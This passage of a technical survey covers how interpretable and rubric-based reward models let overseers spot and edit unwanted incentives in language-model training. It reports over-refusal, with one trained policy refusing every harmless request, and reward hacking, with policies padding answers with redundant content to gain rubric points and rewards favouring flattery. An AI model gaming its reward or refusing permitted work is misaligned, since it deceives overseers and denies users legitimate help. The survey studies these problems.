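where D is how much more likely the male version looks to come from a man, judging only from the model's inputs. A model can therefore inherit the bias only to the extent that its inputs reveal gender. For the text embeddings, D was 0.91 and the gap with unbiased labels was −0.64, a slight tilt toward women. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or 1.18 points in favor of men. Rubric scores barely depend on names and pronouns, so D is close to zero and the labels' bias has almost no way in.

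The measurements were consistent with this explanation. Given one man's and one woman's application, a model using the text embeddings could tell which was which 99.6 percent of the time. Removing names, pronouns and other explicit gender markers lowered this only to 81.3 percent, because subtler patterns remained. A model using the rubric scores was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then simulated admitting the top 20 percent of applicants. At b = 2.5, the text-embedding models admitted almost no women. The rubric models showed almost no bias at any level and admitted classes with higher true scores.

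The text-embedding models predicted the biased labels better than the rubric models did, but they were worse at predicting the original scores. Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score can therefore favor the more biased model if the benchmark's labels share the bias of the training labels.

A rubric does not block a bias that its criteria can express. In another simulation, Isley and colleagues biased the labels toward applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric recorded each applicant's subject, so the models learned to overvalue those subjects. Changing an applicant's apparent gender still made no difference to the predictions, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. The fitted reward for Gemma had a similar problem with sycophancy. Its rubric had a criterion for sycophancy, so the bias could enter through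 that criterion's weight, and someone had to find and correct it.

The setting also favored rubrics, because the staff who helped develop the criteria came from the program whose scores were used as the ground truth. A rubric that leaves out gender cannot account for it where it is relevant, such as in assessing some medical risks.

In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments on policies, the policies learned from responses selected out of small fixed sets, so the edits were shown to work only under weak optimization pressure. It is unknown whether they would hold up under reinforcement learning. Each setting also had only one training run.

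### Measuring what an end-to-end reward favors

An overseer can study an end-to-end reward model without having built it from components. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated how much a finished reward model rewards particular traits. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in a preference dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets. The other 17 were traits that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They then fitted the regression

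r(t) = α_i + Σ_k β_k · f_k(t) + error

where f_k(t) is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 if it does not, and α_i absorbs whatever the two texts in pair i have in common. The coefficient β_k, called the feature imprint, estimates how much the reward rises when a text has the feature and its other labeled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues applied this to an open reward model with 435 million parameters, before and after training it on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, rewards after training ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. An overseer could conclude that training had mostly worked but that the model still rewarded polished writing.

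The trained model also disagreed with the human label on 26 percent of the pairs, including 8 percent where it had agreed before training. Some of these labels are doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels supported the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human label both before and after training, but in only 34 percent of those where it disagreed both times. An overseer can therefore use the disagreements to find labels worth checking.

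The researchers also had another language model rewrite a sample of the texts in a different tone while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points. When rewriting made the preferred text less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13 percent. This is better evidence of an unwanted incentive than a regression coefficient, because the researchers changed the text and measured the effect on the reward.

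An outside auditor could estimate feature imprints for any reward model that returns scores, without access to the network's internals. But imprints, like a factored reward, depend on a list of features, so they miss any trait that isn't on it. Revel and colleagues also warn that different language models can label the same features differently. An imprint can show how strongly a model rewards eloquence, but an overseer who wants to correct that has no weight to edit and has to change the training data or retrain the model. Revel and colleagues suggest labeling preference datasets for such features, so that developers can balance style across the preferred and rejected responses.

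### Weights on features found inside the network

Another approach gives an end-to-end reward editable parts that no one has to list in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes these parts from a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3 8B, using general web text, to describe each text with at most 192 active features out of 65,536. They then attached it to the first half of the language model and trained the combination on ordinary preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o named the features only after training, by reading passages that activated them.

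The resulting model, SARM, had positive weights on features named for ethical considerations and for calculations, and negative weights on features named for offensive language and harmful advice. The names describe the features only loosely. The passages that activated the "ethical considerations" feature included a routine offer to answer more questions, and one that activated the offensive-language feature recommended living frugally. No concept labels ensure that a feature matches its name, and training also adjusted the layers that feed into the autoencoder, so a feature can represent whatever helps to predict preferences.

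Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested one edit to the reward. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. This raised the rewards for correct responses to safety prompts and hardly changed the rewards for all other responses. They did not train a policy on the edited reward, so the effect on behavior is unknown.

The design did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a leading end-to-end model at the time, which had nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Later end-to-end models trained on much more data have scored above 84.

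*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, mainly to save computation. It selects 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal activity. SparseRM measures how strongly the model's activity on a response points in each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network computes the reward from the measurements. Only this network needs training, and it has less than 1 percent of the parameters that other reward models adjust.

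The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs with different inputs to the small network, in percent.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| All of the layer's activity | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, as they did in Luo and colleagues' work with a larger set of components. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the directions mean anything to a person. Policies trained with the selected directions scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with all of the layer's activity. Liu, Li and colleagues think the selected directions are less affected by the change from training data to newly generated responses.

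SparseRM is harder to edit than SARM. Its final network is nonlinear, so the effect of one direction depends on the others, and an overseer has no single weight to read or change.

### When the largest contribution is not the cause

Researchers can also analyze an ordinary reward model part by part without changing its design. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this. An end-to-end reward model usually computes its reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer. Those numbers are the sum of what each earlier part of the network added, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per part. Nadaf studied two models, an end-to-end Skywork model and ArmoRM, each with 64 such parts.

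The contributions suggest that the reward is located near the end of the network. In each category where Nadaf ranked the contributors, the final processing block was among the ten largest for at least 192 of 200 pairs.

Nadaf then tested whether the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest causal effects on the reward. The test replaces a part's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how much the reward changes. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last block had the largest contribution, at 5.60, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the first block's activity changed the reward by 30.31. Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. An overseer who disabled the largest contributor might barely change the reward,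 because other parts of the network can compensate.

These correlations come from only three pairs per model, so their exact values mean little. Nadaf's tests for reward hacking are even smaller. Skywork appeared to penalize a confident tone and ArmoRM to reward it, but that test used only two pairs of responses.

Researchers can also use the library to look for whole concepts. Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's internal activity that represents agreement with the user. Adding more of this direction raised the reward steadily by about one point per unit. Nadaf proposes removing such a direction from the final layer's weights and checking whether a policy trained on the edited reward becomes less agreeable. Nobody has reported that experiment for this library yet.

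In the final step of a factored reward, changing one score while the others stay fixed changes the reward by exactly that score's weight times the change, so there is no such gap between contribution and cause. The gap can still exist inside the network that produces each score, and factoring the reward doesn't make that network easier to inspect.

### What each approach lets an overseer change

| Approach | What the overseer can see | What the overseer can edit | What the researchers tested |
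|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward (Gaebler and colleagues) | Weights on 89 criteria written in advance | Any weight, or the sign it may take | Edited rewards changed how policies behaved |
| Feature imprints (Revel and colleagues) | Estimated effects of 19 listed features | Nothing directly | Rewriting texts changed rewards |
| SARM (Zhang, Shi and colleagues) | Weights on features that a model named afterwards | Any weight | One edit changed rewards |
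| SparseRM (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Strength of 256 directions | No separate weights | No edits |
| reward-lens (Nadaf) | Contributions and effects of parts of the network | Possibly the final layer's weights | Changes to internal activity changed rewards |

Only the rubric reward has evidence for the whole process, from seeing an incentive to changing a policy. The other approaches might also work, but their researchers did not train policies on edited rewards. The approaches also suit different situations. A developer designing a reward can write criteria first, while an auditor given a finished end-to-end model can only study it from outside or take it apart.

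An overseer can also combine the two approaches. Feature imprints work on a factored reward too, so an overseer could use them to test whether its clarity score also rewards length. An overseer could also use features discovered inside a network to find criteria that nobody thought to write.

### Do component scores help people oversee a reward?

All of these experiments measure rewards and policies, but the claim about oversight is also about people. If it is correct, people who see component scores and weights should find unwanted incentives more often, or predict a policy's behavior more accurately, than people who see only a total score. A limited search found no study that tests this for language-model rewards.

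Related results don't settle it. In RubricBench, people judged responses more accurately with human-written criteria than with model-written ones, but they were choosing between answers, not auditing a reward. Gaebler and colleagues found and corrected an incentive for sycophancy, but they had designed the rubric themselves, and sycophancy is a well-known fault of reward models. An outsider facing 89 correlated weights might overlook a less familiar problem. Readable names could even do harm if they make an overseer confident in a score that measures something other than what it is named for.

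A researcher could test the claim by planting a known bias in several rewards, as in the experiment with job recommendations. One group of overseers would see the component weights, a second would see an end-to-end reward with feature imprints, and a third would see only total rewards and sample responses. The researcher would count how many people in each group found the planted bias and how many reported a bias that was not there. Each group would then correct its reward, and the researcher would train a policy on each corrected reward to see whether the bias was gone.

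## Combining named components with an end-to-end reward

Developers have combined the two designs in several ways since 2022. Named components let an overseer see and change which qualities earn reward, but they cover only the qualities someone listed. An end-to-end reward model learns from people's overall choices, so it can pick up unlisted qualities, but also unwanted biases.

### Why keep both

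*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for scoring criteria separately. The difference in overall quality between two responses is

overall difference = α · Δ + Z

where Δ is the difference on one criterion, such as honesty, α is how much that criterion counts, and Z is the contribution of everything else. An overall verdict depends only on the total. If the total is 0.5, honesty may have contributed 0.8 and everything else −0.3, or honesty −0.2 and everything else 0.7. In the second case, training on the verdict rewards the less honest response, and the label does not reveal this.

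In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that criteria scored one at a time can miss how the parts of a response work together. For example, a travel plan might meet separate criteria for cost, sights and rest but be impossible to carry out in one day. They therefore add an overall score from the same judge. On RewardBench 2, the judge scored 80.0 on its own and 85.1 with the full method, which averages the rubric score, the overall score and the results of automatic checks on requirements such as length. This gain doesn't prove that the overall score covers qualities missing from the rubrics, because averaging noisy scores helps whenever their errors differ.

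### Sparrow's two reward models

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could cite web pages as evidence, was an early example of this combination. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained two kinds of reward model from a language model with 70 billion parameters. The preference model learned from raters' choices of the best response, so it was an end-to-end reward model. The rule model took a conversation and one of 23 written rules, such as a ban on financial advice, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. Its labels came from raters who tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether they had succeeded.

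The reward for a response was

preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The two models' scores had different ranges, so the researchers standardized each one before adding them.

Training on the preference score alone led people to prefer the responses more often, but the policy also broke more rules. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and adding adversarial conversations to the training data reduced them further. People still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of adversarial conversations. It also generated eight responses each time and chose the best, so this result is not due to the two reward models alone.

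Specific rules made violations easier to detect. When predicting whether a conversation broke any rule, the rule model had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained without separate rules. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random non-violation. But when raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered.

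Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of five rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that many of the raters who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules and may have chosen responses that broke them. If so, the preference score could reward responses that the rule score penalizes.

### Adding rules to a helpfulness reward

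OpenAI used a similar combination for safety training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with an end-to-end reward model trained only on helpfulness. They then wrote yes-or-no propositions about responses, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticizes the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true, and the total reward is

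R_total = R_helpful + Σ_k w_k · φ_k

where the φs are these probabilities and some combinations of them. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on whether the policy should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.

The researchers fitted the weights to artificial responses that they had ranked using their safety rules. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

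Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2 points to bomb-making instructions and 1 to a polite refusal. The loss reaches zero only if the rules give the refusal at least 2 points more than the instructions, which puts its total reward at least 1 point ahead. The weights therefore correct the helpfulness model where its ranking conflicts with the rules. Fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The researchers compared three policies, and members of the team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

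| Reward used in training | Responses without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Model trained on helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and caused few extra refusals. Human safety labels made the policy even safer, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

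The first reward model trained on human safety labels had a more serious fault. The policy trained with it refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had included a refusal as an example of a bad response. Mu and colleagues discovered the problem only after training a policy, and had to add refusals to the data and retrain. With named propositions, a developer can penalize such refusals directly.

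### One network with two outputs

Sparrow and Rule-Based Rewards add up scores from separate models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead train one network to produce both kinds of score. Their model is called SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model). The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features, f. One output layer computes an end-to-end score from f, and another computes ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Training minimizes

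average of −log σ(w · (f(preferred) − f(rejected))) + average of ‖W f(response) − ratings‖²

The loss combines a Bradley–Terry term for pairwise preferences with a squared-error term for the attribute scores. Both terms adjust the shared features, so attribute ratings can improve the end-to-end score and preferences can improve the attribute scores. The preferences and ratings can come from different responses.

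A theorem links the two scores:

average attribute score ≥ c · (end-to-end score) − ε

It makes four assumptions:

- The features have a maximum size.
- The features vary in every direction, in both sets of training data.
- On the whole, attribute ratings do not fall as the end-to-end score rises.
- Both output layers have reached their best possible weights.

The constant c is larger when the ratings and the end-to-end score are more closely related. The constant ε depends on the size of the features and on the part of the attribute scores that is unrelated to preference.

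The theorem sets only a lower bound on the attribute average, so a response with a higher end-to-end score can still have a lower average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an end-to-end score of 4 guarantees an average of at least 1, and a score of 2 guarantees at least 0. A good average can also hide a bad score on one attribute, and in HelpSteer2 the average includes verbosity. The third assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and the proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss. The same reasoning would apply to attribute scores fitted later on frozen features, as in ArmoRM, so the case for joint training depends on experiments.

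### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and optimized a policy on prompts from another. A larger reward model trained on the second dataset gave the gold score. They used attribute ratings only for responses already in the preference data, so SMORM had more labels but no extra text. They optimized the policy with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and also with best-of-n using up to 405 responses.

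They also tried averaging the scores of separately trained end-to-end and attribute models. This average raised the gold score steadily under reinforcement learning but did worse than the end-to-end model alone under best-of-n. The researchers blame the best-of-n result on the attribute model, which was weak because good attribute ratings are scarce. SMORM had higher gold scores than both the average and the end-to-end model in both tests, and its end-to-end score alone worked about as well as the average of its two outputs.

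The attribute scores also suggest how the ordinary end-to-end model failed. As the policy optimized that model's reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM, all five scores rose. However, these scores came from SMORM's own attribute output, so they are not independent evidence.

Another experiment tested whether joint training helps without additional labels. The researchers converted attribute ratings into preference pairs and trained both outputs on them. Joint training raised the attribute output's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback, but both results were still close to the score of about 50 expected from guessing.

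If a developer uses only SMORM's end-to-end score, the reward has no named weights to inspect or edit. The developer can still use the attribute scores for monitoring during training, as in the analysis of the policy's responses.

### When parts of a rubric fall as the total rises

A rubric score can also hide losses in its parts. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts with rubrics, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The criteria vary from prompt to prompt, so a language model sorted them into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

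The total score kept rising, but the communication style score stopped improving. Scores on its conciseness criteria, which made up a third of its weight, fell steadily. The policy was earning points by listing irrelevant or redundant content. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose at first and then fell.

The researchers also adjusted each dimension's score by subtracting the part that earlier dimensions predicted. Factual reliability declined on these adjusted scores too, but this is weaker evidence than the decline in conciseness, which was measured on unadjusted scores. An adjusted score can fall when a dimension stays flat while related dimensions improve.

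Xia and colleagues attribute the problem partly to imbalance, because the dimensions that improved had much more weight than those that stagnated or fell. Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), has three steps:

1. Calculate the weighted share of criteria that a response meets in each dimension covered by the rubric.
2. Normalize each dimension's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt, as GDPO does with separate rewards.
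3. Average the normalized scores with equal weights, then normalize the result again.

Suppose a rubric has six criteria on content and one on conciseness, all with equal weight. The last column shows the average before the final normalization.

| Response | Content criteria met | Concise | Ordinary rubric score | FRDA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | No | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| B | 4 of 6 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
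| C | 5 of 6 | No | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| D | 3 of 6 | No | 0.43 | −0.83 |

A ranks first under the ordinary score, but B ranks first under FRDA because it is the only concise response. Equal weights would be a drawback here if the two content criteria that B missed were essential, because FRDA would then reinforce the wrong response most strongly.

In the experiments, FRDA did better than the ordinary rubric score in all three subjects. The table shows scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, late in training. It includes the better of two versions of rubric dropout, which removes random criteria at each step.

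| Test | Ordinary rubric | Rubric dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The gain on Arena-Hard was 5.05 points before rounding. FRDA's advantage over dropout was smallest in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. Its total rubric score rose about as fast as the ordinary method's, so slower training does not explain the results. Its responses were shorter, averaging 4,496 at the last step compared with 5,180.

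The normalization in the second step is essential because without it, dimensions whose scores vary widely dominate the average. When the researchers averaged the dimensions without normalizing them, the Arena-Hard score fell to 64.8, below that of the ordinary rubric.

### Adding only what the rubric does not explain

FRDA can rebalance only the dimensions that a rubric covers. To cover the rest, Xia and colleagues' second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), uses an end-to-end reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. Because this model's score overlaps with the rubric (both reward correct answers, for example), RSDC subtracts the part that the rubric dimensions can predict and adds only the remainder, called the residual.

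With one rubric score r and one end-to-end score p, both standardized and with correlation ρ, the residual is

u = (p − ρ · r) / √(1 − ρ²)

The division gives the residual the same spread as the rubric score. If ρ is 0.6, the divisor is 0.8. The last two columns below show the rubric score averaged with the full end-to-end score and with the residual, respectively.

| Response | Rubric, r | End-to-end, p | Predicted from rubric, 0.6r | Residual, u | Average of r and p | Average of r and u |
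|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.35 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

A and B have the same end-to-end score, but B has a larger residual because its rubric score predicts a lower end-to-end score. C's end-to-end score is above average but lower than its rubric score predicts, so its residual is negative. Subtracting the predicted scores moves B ahead of C.

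On Arena-Hard, the late average was 79.6 with RSDC, 78.1 with the rubric and end-to-end scores simply added together, and 77.1 with the end-to-end reward alone. Treating the full end-to-end score as another FRDA dimension also gave 78.1, so RSDC's subtraction added about 1.5 points. The end-to-end reward alone had a larger lead over the rubrics, beating the ordinary rubric by 9.7 points and FRDA by 4.6. Arena-Hard measures overall preference, so it may favor a policy trained on overall preferences. The researchers tested RSDC only on chat because they had no suitable end-to-end reward models for science and medicine.

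### The cost of an unnamed component

The residual has no name, so an auditor cannot read what it rewards. It may contain a quality the rubric missed, such as humor, or a bias, such as a preference for flattery, and the subtraction cannot separate the two.

It can even make a bias stronger. Suppose the rubric measures quality, q, perfectly, and the end-to-end score is 0.8q + 0.6f, where f is flattery. Suppose also that quality and flattery are unrelated and vary equally. The correlation between the two scores is 0.8, so the residual is

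(0.8q + 0.6f − 0.8q) / 0.6 = f

The residual contains only flattery. Adding it to the rubric score gives q + f, so flattery accounts for half the variance in the reward. Adding the two original scores instead would give 1.8q + 0.6f, and flattery would account for only 10 percent of the variance.

The weights also become harder to interpret. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the sum of the rubric score and the residual equals 0.25r + 1.25p, so the end-to-end score counts five times as much as the rubric score. If the correlation exceeds about 0.71, the coefficient of r is negative, so raising the rubric score without changing the end-to-end score would lower the reward. With several dimensions, RSDC also subtracts the earlier ones from the later ones, so a dimension named "communication style" no longer includes everything its name covers.

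### Measuring and limiting the unnamed share

One remedy is to measure how much the residual matters. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) does this for image classifiers that combine named concepts with an unnamed channel, measuring how often a prediction stays the same after the channel is removed. For a reward, a developer could measure the share of response pairs that keep their order without the residual. In the three-response example, the rubric alone ranks the responses A, C, B and the combined reward ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three pairs keep their order, so the score is 67 percent.

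*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) checks where a model uses its unnamed channel. On images of clothing, the channel varied little for trousers, which the named concepts fully identified, and more for shirts, which they did not fully identify. A developer could similarly check that the residual varies little on prompts with thorough rubrics. This check has to use the residual before RSDC rescales it, because rescaling can make a small residual look large.

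A developer could also cap the residual's share. RSDC gives it the same weight as each named dimension. With four uncorrelated named dimensions and a weight of λ on the residual, the residual's share of the variance is

λ² / (4 + λ²)

This is 20 percent when λ is 1 and about 6 percent when λ is 0.5. A lower weight also reduces the benefit of any good qualities in the residual. It does not guarantee safety, because a small reward for flattery at every training step can still change a policy considerably. The developer would need to keep measuring the residual on new responses and comparing it with the residual on the starting policy's responses.

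A limited search found no experiment that measured or capped an unnamed residual's share of a language-model reward, though some changed the balance for other reasons. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on their overall score during training, but their comparisons with untrained policies do not isolate the effect of this change. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness model's score on safety-related prompts, the policy refused slightly more harmless requests. They also multiplied their basic set of hand-set rule weights by ten, which reduced the helpfulness model's influence. The resulting policy was about as safe as the one trained with human safety labels and refused far fewer harmless requests. However, hand-set weights generally caused more of these refusals than fitted weights did.
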